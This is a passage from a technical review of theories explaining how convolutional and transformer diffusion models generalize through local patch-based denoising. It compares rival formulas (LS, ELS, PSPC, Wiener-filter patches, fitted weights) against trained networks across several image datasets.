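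With 5 by 5 patches, the U-Net and the formula agreed to about 25 decibels or better on all three tasks. The other two networks gave similar results, and agreement was 2 to 3 decibels higher on clothing than on photographs. Some of the agreement on missing squares is easy to achieve because, for 121 of the 225 missing pixels, the whole 5 by 5 patch lies inside the hole and gives neither the network nor the formula any information about what belongs there. With 11 by 11 patches, agreement was lower, above 20 decibels in most cases.

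The researchers also tested ResNets with 11 by 11 receptive fields on larger images of 128 by 128 pixels. One set consisted of knee MRI scans reconstructed from a quarter of the usual measurements.

| Task | Noise level σ | PSNR on training images | PSNR on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI reconstruction | 0.01 | 32.9 | 28.7 |
| MRI reconstruction | 0.3 | 32.4 | 30.4 |
| Removing noise from faces | 0.05 | 30.1 | 25.0 |
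| Removing noise from faces | 0.5 | 27.0 | 29.3 |
| Reversing blur on faces | 0.05 | 27.0 | 24.7 |
| Reversing blur on faces | 0.5 | 30.0 | 30.8 |

The match is weakest on new images at low noise. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the training data. Training inputs are noisy versions of training images, and at low noise they cover only the immediate surroundings of those images. Elsewhere the training loss barely constrains the network's output, so it can differ from the formula's. Their measurements support this explanation, since among new faces at σ = 0.05 the match was worse for inputs that were less probable under the training distribution.

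In those gaps the formula switches abruptly from one nearest patch to another, while networks' outputs tend to change gradually. Nguyen and colleagues therefore averaged the formula over 50 slightly perturbed copies of each input, much as Scarvelis and colleagues smoothed the optimal denoiser. At σ = 0.05, this improved agreement with the network by 1 to 3 decibels and image restoration by about 1 decibel. Locality and equivariance therefore don't fully describe even networks built to satisfy both exactly, because smoothness also matters.

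Two further tests suggest that the formula's match with the network extends beyond familiar pictures. When a network trained on faces restored CIFAR-10 photographs, its output still matched the face-based formula to more than 25 decibels at high noise. At low noise, the match was about 3 decibels worse than on faces. Changing the number of training faces from 1,000 to 50,000 hardly affected the match.

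### Whether predicting outputs explains a network

Kamb and Ganguli call their theory "completely mechanistically interpretable". Mechanistic interpretability usually means working out what individual parts of a trained network compute. They acknowledge that their approach is different. Apart from measuring patch sizes, they derived the formula from the data and two constraints without looking inside a network. They conclude that the two constraints are "sufficient to explain the creativity of convolution-only diffusion models".

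This can reasonably be called an explanation, because the formula makes specific predictions about the effects of changing the network or the data, and several of them hold. When the border information is removed, LS fails and ELS does much better. Small late patches account for the extra legs. In image restoration, the formula predicts when a preliminary correction will help. The correction helps with filling in a hole because it deletes the noise inside, but it hurts when reversing a blur because a full inverse amplifies the noise. Luca Ambrogioni, a computer scientist at Radboud University, told Quanta Magazine that the strength of Kamb and Ganguli's paper is its "very accurate predictions of something very nontrivial".

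The formula also shows which training images contribute to each pixel. Nguyen and colleagues coloured every restored pixel according to the training image that supplied at least half of its weight. At low noise, large connected regions came from a single image. However, this map describes the formula's calculation, and the network may produce the same pixel values in a different way.

The networks can't be carrying out the formula literally. For a 5 by 5 colour patch and 10,000 training images, the formula compares 75 values with each of about 10 million patches, which takes roughly 770 million subtractions per pixel. A network with four million parameters performs at most about four million multiplications per pixel. Nguyen and colleagues measured 4 milliseconds for the network and 0.7 seconds for the formula. They also note that the network has only 13% as many parameters as the training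 set has pixel values. That understates the network's storage, since a parameter typically takes four bytes and a pixel value one, but the network still has room for only about half of the data. It must use some compressed method that gives similar answers, and we can't tell from the formula what that method is.

The U-Net, the ResNet and the PatchMLP have quite different layer structures but produce nearly the same restored images, so a formula that matches the outputs of all three can't describe the internal workings of any one of them. Similarly, someone who knows that a program sorts lists can predict its outputs without knowing which sorting method it uses.

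The formula explains why the outputs look as they do, including errors such as a third trouser leg, but it is not "mechanistic" in the usual sense. It is not enough to find the weights that produce the leg, or to predict what a network does with inputs that its training data left unconstrained, where Nguyen and colleagues found the match between formula and network to be weakest.

A more serious problem for the claim that the two constraints are sufficient is that the U-Net's receptive field covers the entire image, so its architecture barely enforces locality. The best denoiser it can represent is essentially the optimal denoiser. ELS predicts the U-Net well only because ELS uses smaller patches, whose sizes Kamb and Ganguli calibrated to the network. The derivation explains what a network generates at a given patch size, but not why a network that could use the whole image relies on so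 little of it.

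## Whether locality comes from the network or from the data

A U-Net can use the whole image, but Kamb and Ganguli's formulas predict the images it generates only when the patches are much smaller than the whole image. There are three explanations for this locality. Kamb and Ganguli attribute it to convolutional layers. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* treats it as a bias that image networks share whatever their design. Lukoianov and colleagues trace it to correlations between pixels in the training images. Each explanation has its own formula, and the formulas differ mainly in how they select the pixels to compare.

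### Locality from convolution

Kamb and Ganguli argue that a network's design limits what it can output, because training cannot add connections that the design lacks. This argument holds exactly for their ResNet. In one denoising step, its output at a pixel can depend only on input within eight pixels, so it cannot compute the optimal denoiser.

The argument is weaker for the U-Net, and it doesn't explain why the best patch size shrinks during sampling, since a network's receptive field is the same at every noise level. Transformers don't have a limited receptive field, so they are a good test of whether locality comes from the network.

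### The same bias in different designs

*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* reports such a test on four CIFAR-10 networks. DDPM++ and NCSN++ are U-Nets with some self-attention. The other two, a DiT and a U-ViT, are transformers that cut the image into squares of 4 by 4 and 2 by 2 pixels, respectively. The researchers compared the networks with the optimal denoiser on noisy training images, at 150 noise levels σ from 0.01 to 100. The networks matched it closely at low and high noise but differed from it when σ was between about 0.3 and 10. Near σ = 3, where the differences were large, the networks' outputs still resembled one another.

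To find out which input pixels matter, the researchers computed gradient sensitivity maps. The map for output pixel p gives each input pixel q the value

$$G_p(q;\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_z\sum_c\left|\frac{\partial D_{p,c}(z;\sigma)}{\partial z_{q,c}}\right|,$$

where c runs over the three colour channels and the average is over 1,000 noisy images. A large value means that a small change at q has a large effect on the output at p.

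For DDPM++, a 3 by 3 square around the output pixel held half of the map's total at σ = 0.03. At σ = 30, it took a 13 by 13 square to hold half. If every input pixel mattered equally, the square would be about 23 pixels wide. NCSN++ and the DiT showed the same trend, so a transformer can become most sensitive to nearby pixels even though its design gives it equal access to distant ones. Distant pixels may still matter, because hundreds of weak responses can add up.

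The paper's explanation is that local computation adds little to the training loss. At very low noise, a noisy training image is so close to its original that even a small patch is enough to identify it. At very high noise, the posterior weights are nearly equal whether the denoiser compares patches or whole images. In both cases the average over patches agrees with the optimal denoiser. The two differ at intermediate noise, which is also where the networks depart from the optimal denoiser.

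During sampling, the noisy image is generally not a noisy copy of any training image, so the choice between patches and whole images matters more. On noisy images from DDPM++'s sampling runs, averages over patches matched the network better than the optimal denoiser did at all noise levels below about 3. Patches of size 3 by 3 worked especially well at noise levels below 0.3.

This argument explains why a local solution can have a low training loss, but not why training produces one, since the optimal denoiser's loss is even lower.

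### Averaging overlapping patches

The paper's formula is the patch set posterior composite, or PSPC. Like LS, it compares a noisy patch with the patches at the same position in the training images. LS keeps only the estimate for the patch's centre pixel, while PSPC estimates the entire patch and then averages the estimates wherever patches overlap:

$$D_q(z;\sigma)=\frac{1}{n_q}\sum_{P\ni q}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i^{P}(z)\,x_i(q).$$

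Here P runs over the n_q patches that contain pixel q, and the posterior weights wᵢᴾ come from comparing patch P alone.

PSPC-Square uses every square patch of a given width that fits inside the image, and the width depends on the noise level. With 3 by 3 patches, the output at most pixels is an average of nine estimates, which together use a 5 by 5 area of the image.

PSPC-Flex builds one patch for each pixel from that pixel's sensitivity map. It adds input pixels in order of sensitivity until the patch holds a set share of the map's total. The share depends on the noise level, and the patch can have any shape.

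The training set of one black and one white image shows the effect of averaging. Suppose a noisy image at very low noise has a straight vertical boundary between a white area and a black one. For a white pixel beside the boundary, six of the nine pixels in the 3 by 3 patch centred on it are white, so LS returns white, or +1. PSPC-Square averages over all nine 3 by 3 patches that contain the pixel. Six of them have a white majority and three have a black one, so it returns (6 − 3)/9, or about 0.33. Averaging smooths the joins between patches, but it also blurs real edges.

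The researchers compared both versions with DDPM++ on CIFAR-10, human faces and animal faces, and plotted the mean squared error at each noise level:

- The composites had much lower errors than the optimal denoiser and the smoothed formula of Scarvelis and colleagues.
- Their advantage over the Wiener filter lay mostly between σ = 0.3 and σ = 3.
- On noisy images from sampling runs, PSPC-Flex generally had the lowest error of all the formulas.

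On CIFAR-10, other trained networks matched DDPM++ better than PSPC-Flex did, though the DiT's lead was small.

The researchers also ran the full sampler from 1,000 seeds and used a copy-detection model to compare the finished pictures with the networks'. PSPC-Flex had an average similarity of 0.55, against 0.34 for both the optimal denoiser and the Wiener filter. Zhang and colleagues counted two pictures as copies at a similarity of 0.6. The PSPC-Flex pictures had the right colours and layout but also visible flaws, which the researchers attribute to errors that begin midway through sampling and build up.

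The paper calls its method training-free, but the patches depend on a trained network. The widths of the square patches come from comparisons with network outputs, and the shapes of the flexible ones come from DDPM++'s gradients. Although its patches came from DDPM++, PSPC-Flex also predicted the outputs of NCSN++, the DiT and the U-ViT better than any other formula in the comparison did, as one would expect if the networks share a bias.

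### Patches from pixel correlations

Lukoianov and colleagues derive the patches without a network. They start from the denoiser's Jacobian, whose row p shows how output pixel p responds to every input pixel, and call it the sensitivity field. If the field is the same for every noisy image, the denoiser is linear, and the best linear denoiser is the Wiener filter. The field is then the matrix

$$W=\Sigma(\Sigma+\sigma^2 I)^{-1},$$

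which depends only on the noise level and the covariance of the training images.

A row of three pixels shows why this field shrinks as the noise falls. Suppose each pixel has variance 1, neighbours have a correlation of 0.9, and the two end pixels have a correlation of 0.81. The filter estimates the first pixel with these weights:

| Noise level σ | First pixel | Second pixel | Third pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
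| 10 | 0.0098 | 0.0088 | 0.0079 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.041 | 0.0019 |

At high noise no single pixel is reliable, so the filter averages all the correlated ones almost equally. At low noise the first pixel is accurate, and the third adds little to what the second provides. In general, the filter W is close to Σ/σ² at high noise and to I − σ²Σ⁻¹ at low noise. The entries of Σ⁻¹ measure how two pixels are related once all the others are known, and in photographs it is mostly near neighbours that are related in this way.

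The power spectrum gives the width of the field. When image statistics are the same at every position, the principal components are waves, and the filter keeps a share S(k)/(S(k) + σ²) of a wave with frequency k and power S(k). The weights for one output pixel are the Fourier transform of this share. For a row of L pixels with S(k) = C/k², they fall off with distance r as

$$\exp(-|r|/\ell),\qquad \ell=\frac{L\sigma}{2\pi\sqrt{C}}.$$

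If ℓ is one pixel at σ = 1, the weights above 2% of the peak cover 3, 7, 15 and 31 pixels at σ = 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. The width is proportional to σ, as in the information-theoretic account of patch size. The field is compact because the share changes gradually with frequency. A spectrum with a sharp peak at one frequency would produce ripples across the whole image.

*Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026) similarly proves that a power-law spectrum can make the best denoiser local for Gaussian data whose statistics don't vary with position. The paper also finds this kind of locality outside images, in robot control, where each data point is a sequence of movements. These sequences also have power-law spectra, and at low noise the estimate of one movement depended mostly on the movements just before and after it.

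### From a filter to a patch

To turn row p of the Wiener filter into a patch, Lukoianov and colleagues set every entry above a cut-off to 1 and the rest to 0. The cut-off is a fraction of the row's largest entry. With m_p for the resulting mask of ones and zeros, their formula is

$$D_p(z;\sigma)=\sum_i w_i^{\,p}(z)\,x_i(p),\qquad w_i^{\,p}(z)\propto\exp\!\big(-\|m_p\odot(z-x_i)\|^2/2\sigma^2\big),$$

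where ⊙ multiplies the two images pixel by pixel. This is LS with a different patch shape for each pixel. The formula isn't linear, since the Wiener filter only selects which pixels to compare.

They also prove that using ones and zeros instead of graded weights loses nothing. If someone multiplies a noisy pixel by 0.01 before passing it to the denoiser, the denoiser can undo this by multiplying it by 100. The best denoiser therefore changes only when a pixel's weight is zero, which removes the pixel entirely.

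This proof does not say where to cut. A Wiener filter computed from real images rarely contains exact zeros, so without a cut-off nearly every pixel would stay in the mask and the formula would become the optimal denoiser. Lukoianov and colleagues tried several cut-offs and compared the finished pictures with a network's. A higher cut-off gives smaller patches, and the scores are average r²:

| Cut-off | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ faces | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
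|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 2% | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.21 | −0.41 |

The covariance determines the shape of each patch and how its size changes with noise, but the overall size depends on a number that suits some datasets better than others. Calibrating one number per dataset is still far less work than calibrating a patch size for every sampling step.

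The main comparison used 2% for photographs and 0.5% for digits and clothing. The target was a U-Net without self-attention, and each score is an average over 128 seeds at 10 sampling steps. The last column compares the target with a second network of the same design, trained from different initial weights.

| Dataset | Formula, r² | Formula, squared error | Wiener filter, r² | Wiener filter, squared error | Second network, r² |
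|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.59 | 0.028 | 0.41 | 0.032 | 0.85 |
| CelebA-HQ | 0.90 | 0.016 | 0.82 | 0.031 | 0.98 |
| AFHQ | 0.76 | 0.019 | 0.60 | 0.025 | 0.93 |
| MNIST | 0.49 | 0.153 | 0.47 | 0.161 | 0.97 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.52 | 0.125 | 0.45 | 0.137 | 0.95 |

The formula beat the Wiener filter on both measures on every dataset, and also beat the paper's re-implementation of Kamb and Ganguli's formula. It came closest to the second network on faces. On digits it was barely better than the filter and far below the second network, so covariance-based patches leave most of the gap between the filter and that network unexplained.

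The CIFAR-10 scores need some caution because they vary between experiments. At the same 2% cut-off, the formula scores 0.59 in the main comparison and 0.67 in the cut-off experiment. The Wiener filter's score rises from 0.41 to 0.67 in another experiment that used only 16 seeds, though the formula still scored higher there, at 0.77.

On photographs, the formula's pictures were also closer to training images than the network's were. On CIFAR-10, their average distance to the nearest training image was 0.040, about half the second network's 0.079. The patches therefore still allow more copying than the network does.

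### Faces, and a letter hidden in photographs

In varied photographs, a pixel's most informative neighbours are the ones around it, wherever it is in the frame. In photographs of centred faces, distant features are also related. One eye contains information about the other that the skin between them doesn't, so the Wiener filter gives the distant eye some weight. Lukoianov and colleagues found the same kind of pattern in a U-Net trained on CelebA-HQ. The map for a pixel near the left eye had a complicated shape, quite unlike the map for a pixel at the centre of the face. When they ran Kamb and Ganguli's formula on these faces, its square patches erased eyes and blurred features that the covariance-based patches preserved.

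On CIFAR-10, Lukoianov and colleagues compared the sensitivity fields of a U-Net and a DiT with the Wiener filter's at seven stages of sampling. The three looked alike, but the comparison was by eye, for the centre pixel only, and with each map scaled separately. They mapped the estimate of the clean image, D, rather than the noise estimate, (z − D)/σ, where z is the noisy image and σ the noise level. At high noise, D hardly responds to any single pixel, so a map of the noise estimate shows little besides the output pixel itself.

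A resemblance between maps doesn't show what causes locality, so they also altered the data. They drew one random colour c for each CIFAR-10 image and added it faintly to all the pixels that form a large letter W:

$$\hat x=x+\gamma\,c\,s.$$

Here s is 1 on the W and 0 elsewhere, γ sets the strength, and each colour channel of c is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The average image stays the same, but the pixels of the W now vary together. They then trained a U-Net from scratch on the altered images.

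The Wiener filter predicts when the letter should appear in the sensitivity field. If the W covers n pixels and we treat it as a separate component, the edit gives this component a variance of γ²n/3 in each colour channel. For a W of 100 pixels and γ = 0.1, this variance is 0.33, and the filter would keep half of the component at σ = 0.58. Each pixel changes by about 0.06 on average, compared with a natural variation of about 0.5. With γ = 0.5, the filter would keep half of the component at σ = 2.9.

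For both strengths, a W appeared in the network's sensitivity field at noise levels where the filter predicted it. The unaltered dataset produced the usual compact spot. Since the network's design was the same, the change in the data must have caused the change in the field. Lukoianov and colleagues do not report how strong the W was in the field, and they plotted the field's square root, which makes weak responses easier to see.

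### What each explanation leaves out

The W experiment shows that data can produce a non-local pattern in a U-Net, so convolution alone does not determine the pattern. But this U-Net has layers at several resolutions, which let it connect distant pixels. Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet could not connect the two ends of a wide W in one step, whatever its training data.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues found, using shuffled faces, that even a U-Net doesn't learn every pattern equally well. Shuffling scatters related pixels across the image, which would not have affected a network that simply learned whatever correlations were in its data. Adding one non-local pattern to ordinary photographs is a much easier test.

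Explaining Kamb and Ganguli's results on faces requires both the network and the data. Their two networks trained on the same CelebA images, so the data alone doesn't explain why LS fitted the U-Net better and ELS fitted the ResNet better. Convolution alone also doesn't explain why the U-Net used position on faces but not on CIFAR-10.

Architecture may also explain a disagreement over equivariance. Lukoianov and colleagues found that letting their formula match patches from other positions didn't improve it. For Kamb and Ganguli's CIFAR-10 networks, however, ELS matched the outputs better than LS did, and the gap was larger for the ResNet than for the U-Net. The two studies used different networks and patch shapes, so this comparison is only suggestive.

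Transformers are the clearest evidence against convolution as a general cause of locality. Nothing in a DiT's self-attention favours nearby patches, but its gradients are local. Pixel correlations can explain this and why the sensitive area shrinks as the noise falls. The shared-bias account describes the same facts and adds a reason why training doesn't penalize locality much, but it does not predict the shape of the sensitive area before it is measured.

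The data-based account also has a gap, because the optimal denoiser, which has the lowest loss on the training images, isn't local. Lukoianov and colleagues mapped its sensitivity on CIFAR-10 and found that it resembled the networks' only at high noise and grew without limit at low noise. They derive locality by assuming that the sensitivity field is the same for every input. This assumption restricts the denoiser, just as Kamb and Ganguli's small patches do. The data's covariance then determines what the restricted denoiser looks like.

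Something about networks or their training must therefore make them differ from the optimal denoiser. Lukoianov and colleagues point out that at low noise, training leaves gaps between images, where networks preserve the coarse structure of the input while the optimal denoiser returns the nearest training image. The covariance doesn't explain why networks preserve this structure in regions where they weren't trained.

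A network that generalizes should have a sensitivity field like the Wiener filter's. For an ideal denoiser of photographs in general, the average sensitivity field equals the covariance of the denoiser's errors divided by σ². The same is true of the Wiener filter, whose sensitivity field is its matrix W. Each denoiser's errors are similar at neighbouring pixels, so the two fields look alike. A match between a trained network's field and the Wiener filter's is therefore evidence that the network denoises well, but only weak evidence about how it does so.

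The three explanations are compatible in their moderate forms. The architecture limits which pixels a network can use, and the correlations in the data determine which of those are useful. Local solutions come close to the lowest possible training loss at most noise levels, so training can produce them. Stronger versions of the explanations conflict. Lukoianov and colleagues, for example, write that locality is "not due to the inductive bias of convolutional neural networks". Their evidence supports this for networks that can use the whole image, but not for the ResNet, whose design imposes locality.

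### How far information spreads

The explanations also suggest different ways for distant pixels to become correlated over a sampling run. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, assume a local, equivariant convolutional network and use a method from physics that keeps only effects that matter over long distances. Near the start of sampling, this gives a diffusion equation, so correlations spread through the image as heat spreads through metal. In the notation used here, their range grows as 1/√(1 + σ²), so halving σ at high noise roughly doubles the range.

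They tested this on small networks trained on a grid of +1 and −1 values and on MNIST digits. In both cases, the mutual information between two pixels, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other, grew as the theory predicts.

In a sampler that followed the data distribution exactly, correlations would start to grow at all distances at once. Its noisy images have covariance Σ + σ²I at every noise level σ, where Σ is the covariance of the data, so at high noise the correlation between any two pixels grows as 1/σ² as σ falls. The two eyes of a face would start to become correlated at the same time as two neighbouring pixels. Making the same measurement on a transformer could help separate the explanations. If its correlations also spread outward gradually, neither the covariance of the data nor a limited receptive field could be the reason.

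## The rival formulas under one protocol

Each group that gave an account of locality proposed its own formula and tested it with its own choice of networks, seeds and sampler. Niedoba and colleagues rebuilt the patch formulas in one framework and ran them from the same 1,000 seeds against the same network. In this comparison, the Wiener filter matched or beat most of the patch formulas on r². ELS scored 0.66 on CIFAR-10, below the 0.90 to 0.95 that Kamb and Ganguli had reported.

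### Three choices behind every patch formula

The optimal denoiser compares a noisy image with each training image by adding up squared differences over all pixel values. Niedoba and colleagues multiply the squared difference at pixel value j by a weight q_j:

$$\hat\mu(z)=\sum_{x\in S}w(x)\,x,\qquad w(x)\propto\exp\!\Big(-\sum_j q_j\,(z_j-x_j)^2/2\sigma^2\Big).$$

If q is 1 inside a patch and 0 elsewhere, the posterior weights depend only on how well x matches z inside that patch. The estimate μ̂ is still a whole image, but it is useful mainly in and around the patch. A second set of weights, r, therefore sets how much the estimate counts at each position in the output. A formula computes many such estimates, numbered by ℓ, and combines them:

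$$D_p(z;\sigma)=\frac{\sum_\ell r_{\ell,p}\,\hat\mu_{\ell,p}(z)}{\sum_\ell r_{\ell,p}}.$$

Niedoba and colleagues call this a filtered posterior mean collection, defined by the choice of comparison weights q, combination weights r, and the set S of images to average over.

| Formula | Pixels compared (q) | Pixels each estimate contributes to (r) | Images averaged (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal denoiser | whole image | whole image | training images |
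| LS | square around one pixel | that pixel | training images |
| ELS | square around one pixel | that pixel | training images and their permitted shifts |
| PSPC-Square | any square that fits inside the image | the whole square | training images |
| PSPC-Flex | pixels to which a network's output is most sensitive | the same pixels | training images |
| Lukoianov | pixels above the cut-off in a row of the Wiener filter | one colour value of one pixel | training images |

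ELS fits this form because sliding a patch across a training image gives the same comparisons as sliding the image under a fixed patch. The border rule determines which shifts are allowed, so S differs from pixel to pixel.

The Wiener filter does not belong to the family. Every formula in the table sets each pixel to an average of its source images' values there, so the output can't be brighter than the brightest of those values. The Wiener filter has no such limit, and Niedoba and colleagues describe its images as over-saturated. The smoothed formula of Scarvelis and colleagues is also outside the family, because it averages over several perturbed copies of the noisy image.

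### The comparison on shared seeds

The target was NCSN++, one of the U-Nets with self-attention that Karras and colleagues published. All the denoisers used the same deterministic sampler, with 35 evaluations per picture on CIFAR-10 and 79 on the two face datasets. Pixel values run from −1 to 1. Niedoba and colleagues ran ELS only on CIFAR-10. The last row is their own fitted formula.

| Denoiser | CIFAR-10 r² | CIFAR-10 squared error | FFHQ r² | FFHQ squared error | AFHQ r² | AFHQ squared error |
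|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal denoiser | −0.14 | 0.179 | 0.06 | 0.207 | −0.23 | 0.221 |
| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 0.055 | 0.73 | 0.061 | 0.68 | 0.063 |
| LS | 0.58 | 0.072 | 0.72 | 0.062 | 0.60 | 0.070 |
| ELS | 0.66 | 0.061 | | | | |
| PSPC-Square | 0.57 | 0.056 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.48 | 0.066 |
| PSPC-Flex | 0.67 | 0.042 | 0.74 | 0.045 | 0.58 | 0.057 |
| Lukoianov | 0.69 | 0.043 | 0.69 | 0.048 | 0.38 | 0.069 |
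| Fitted PSPC-Flex with synthetic images | 0.76 | 0.037 | 0.75 | 0.046 | 0.67 | 0.052 |

Every formula is well short of a second trained network, which scores 0.93, 0.94 and 0.85 on the three datasets.

The formulas share seeds, sampler and target, but the comparison is still uneven because they start with different amounts of information about networks. LS, ELS and PSPC-Flex use patches calibrated on another network, DDPM++, while Lukoianov's formula gets only one number, its cut-off.

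The table uses a cut-off of 5% for CIFAR-10 and 2% for the face datasets, as Lukoianov and colleagues recommend. Niedoba and colleagues also tried 5% on the faces. On AFHQ, the r² rose from 0.38 to 0.67 and the squared error fell from 0.069 to 0.051. On FFHQ, the squared error fell from 0.048 to 0.042. At 5%, Lukoianov's formula has a lower squared error than every other formula, including the fitted one, on both face datasets. The ranking of the patch formulas on faces therefore depends on the cut-off, which nobody has derived from theory.

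### Why a linear filter scores so well

The Wiener filter has a higher r² than all five earlier patch formulas on CIFAR-10 and, at the published cut-offs, than all four that were run on AFHQ. On FFHQ, only PSPC-Flex has a higher r², by 0.01. On squared error, the filter does worse than PSPC-Flex on all three datasets and worse than Lukoianov's formula on CIFAR-10 and FFHQ. Lukoianov and colleagues had already found, in their own benchmark, that a linear filter outperformed the earlier formulas based on the optimal denoiser, a result they called surprising.

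The two measures disagree because r² counts errors in low-contrast pictures more heavily. If the published r² is an average over pictures, 1 − r² is the average of e/v, where e is a picture's squared error and v is its variance. Dividing the average squared error by 1 − r² then gives a typical variance for the pictures in which a formula makes its errors. On CIFAR-10 this is about 0.19 for the Wiener filter and 0.13 for PSPC-Flex, so the patch formula's errors are more concentrated in low-contrast pictures. The same is true on both face datasets.

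The visible faults in the pictures may explain this. The filter's main one is excess saturation, which probably does the most harm in high-contrast pictures. Niedoba and colleagues report that the patch formulas get the broad structure right but add fine-grained artefacts. These would do more harm in pale pictures.

The filter reaches an r² of 0.72 by getting the broad layout right, even though it can't reproduce what networks do at intermediate noise. A patch formula can get much of its score the same way, so an r² of 0.7 is not evidence that a network assembles its pictures from patches.

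Experiments that changed the network or the data are better evidence, because the Wiener filter can't account for a third trouser leg copied from local patches. A sharper numerical test would be to subtract the filter's image from the network's and measure how well a patch formula predicts the difference.

### Fitting the weights to a network

In all the earlier formulas q and r are 0 or 1, so a pixel at the edge of a patch counts as much as one next to the centre. Niedoba and colleagues allow any non-negative values and find them by training. At each noise level, they start from the patches of an existing formula and adjust q and r to minimize

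$$\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,\big\|D_{\text{network}}(z;\sigma)-D_{q,r}(z;\sigma)\big\|^2,$$

where the network is DDPM++.

Giving a pixel a fractional weight can change which training image a formula favours. Suppose image A is closer than image B to the noisy centre pixel by 0.4 in squared distance, and B is closer to a pixel at the edge of the patch by 0.6. With equal weights and σ = 0.3, the formula favours B by about 3 to 1. If the edge pixel has a weight of 0.3, B's advantage there shrinks to 0.18, and the formula favours A by about 3.4 to 1.

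Niedoba and colleagues remove the current batch of images from the average while they fit the weights. Each noisy input comes from a training image, which the formula would otherwise include in its average. With very large values of q, the formula could then return the original image at low noise.

Their finding that graded weights help is consistent with the proof by Lukoianov and colleagues that ones and zeros lose nothing, because the two results concern different goals. The proof covers denoisers meant to reach the lowest training loss possible with the pixels they can use. For such a denoiser, a weight of 0.25 is a mistake because it treats a pixel as if its noise had twice the true standard deviation. But networks don't reach the lowest training loss, so a formula meant to imitate them may do better with weights that imply the wrong noise level.

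Fitting q reduced the single-step error of PSPC-Square, PSPC-Flex and Lukoianov's formula on CIFAR-10, mostly at intermediate noise. PSPC-Square improved most, presumably because its square patches were furthest from the best shape. Fitting r also improved all three, especially Lukoianov's formula, which originally took each output value from a single estimate instead of averaging several related ones.

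The third choice is which images to average over. Niedoba and colleagues added between 10,000 and a million altered copies of CIFAR-10 images to the average in PSPC-Flex and measured the single-step error at three noise levels. At low noise, every alteration reduced the error, including shifts, rotations, changes of scale and upside-down copies. At higher noise, some of these increased it. Only mirror images and images generated by DDPM++ helped consistently.

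The researchers suggest that a small patch of a rotated photograph still looks like plausible texture, while a large one shows a scene that would never occur. This may also matter for equivariance, because ELS differs from LS in using shifted copies, and their value seems to depend on the noise level. However, this test used random shifts and filled the gaps at the border with reflected pixels.

For the final version, the researchers fitted q and r together in PSPC-Flex, then doubled the number of images by adding either mirrored or synthetic ones. On CIFAR-10, fitting alone raised r² from 0.67 to 0.73. Adding mirrored images brought it to 0.74, and adding synthetic images brought it to 0.76. On AFHQ, fitting alone raised r² from 0.58 to 0.65, and adding synthetic images brought it to 0.67, just below the Wiener filter's 0.68. On FFHQ, r² rose by only 0.01, and the squared error got slightly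 worse.

### Whether a fitted formula still explains the network

One can object that this procedure replaces one trained model with another. PSPC-Flex computes an estimate for each of the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, and each estimate has 3,072 values of q and 3,072 of r. That makes 6.3 million numbers per noise level and about 113 million over the 18 levels, or three quarters of the number of pixel values in the training set. By comparison, Kamb and Ganguli calibrate about 20 numbers. DDPM++ also generated the synthetic images, so using them brings more of the network into the formula.

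A derivation also explains why its weights take the form they do, which a fit does not. LS compares patches because the best local denoiser must do so, whereas the fitted weights were chosen to imitate DDPM++.

One defence of the fitted formula is that it uses the same weights for every picture at a given noise level, so they can't store the answer for a particular seed. Its output is also still a weighted average whose components anyone can inspect. The formula was tested on a different network, from seeds that weren't used to make the synthetic images. On CIFAR-10, the synthetic images added only 0.02 more than mirrored ones did, so most of the gain doesn't come from the network's own pictures. However, the change of network is a weak safeguard, because DDPM++ and NCSN++ agree so closely that a formula imitating one is bound to resemble the other.

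Fitted weights can also be evidence for a theory that predicts them. Niedoba and colleagues show one set of fitted weights for Lukoianov's formula, at σ = 3.2. The cut-off had turned a smoothly fading row of the Wiener filter into ones and zeros. Training the weights against the network restored a gradual fall-off much like the original row. This supports the view that pixel correlations determine which pixels a network uses, but it is a single example, and the training started from a patch derived from the filter.

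The fitted formula closes about a third of the gap between PSPC-Flex and the second network on CIFAR-10. If training has found weights close to the best, no formula of this kind with fixed weights can close the rest, so closing it must take something else. Niedoba and colleagues suggest comparisons that account for correlations between pixels, or weights that adapt to the input. The second suggestion agrees with Kadkhodaie and colleagues' finding that networks adapt their patterns to the contours of each image. The argument about fixed weights has a loophole, because the training minimized the single-step error and not the error of finished pictures.

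A formula with 113 million fitted parameters is therefore better treated as a measurement of what its family of formulas can achieve than as an explanation. That measurement is doubtful for faces, because Lukoianov's formula gets an equal or lower error on them with one adjusted parameter.

### Why the scores for ELS disagree

Published r² values for ELS on CIFAR-10 range from 0.35, reported by Shang and colleagues, to 0.95. Two other formulas, each run in more than one of the studies, serve as controls. Kamb and Ganguli's scores are medians from 150-step network runs, and the rest are means.

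| Study | Target network | ELS | Optimal denoiser | Wiener filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamb and Ganguli | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.42 | |
| Kamb and Ganguli | U-Net without attention | 0.90 | 0.41 | |
| Kamb and Ganguli | U-Net with attention | 0.77 | 0.48 | |
| Niedoba and colleagues | NCSN++ | 0.66 | −0.14 | 0.72 |
| Shang and colleagues | U-Net with attention removed | 0.41 | −0.40 | 0.55 |
| Shang and colleagues | DDPM++ | 0.35 | −0.24 | 0.47 |
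| Shang and colleagues | NCSN++ | 0.39 | −0.23 | 0.46 |

Self-attention is a plausible cause of the low scores, but it can't be the only one. Kamb and Ganguli's formula assumes locality, and their score drops from 0.90 to 0.77 when the U-Net has attention. But Shang and colleagues got a lower score, 0.41, against a U-Net without attention. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* also reports median scores of roughly 0.85 to 0.93 for patch formulas against U-Nets with attention and diffusion transformers early in training, so attention doesn't prevent a close match.

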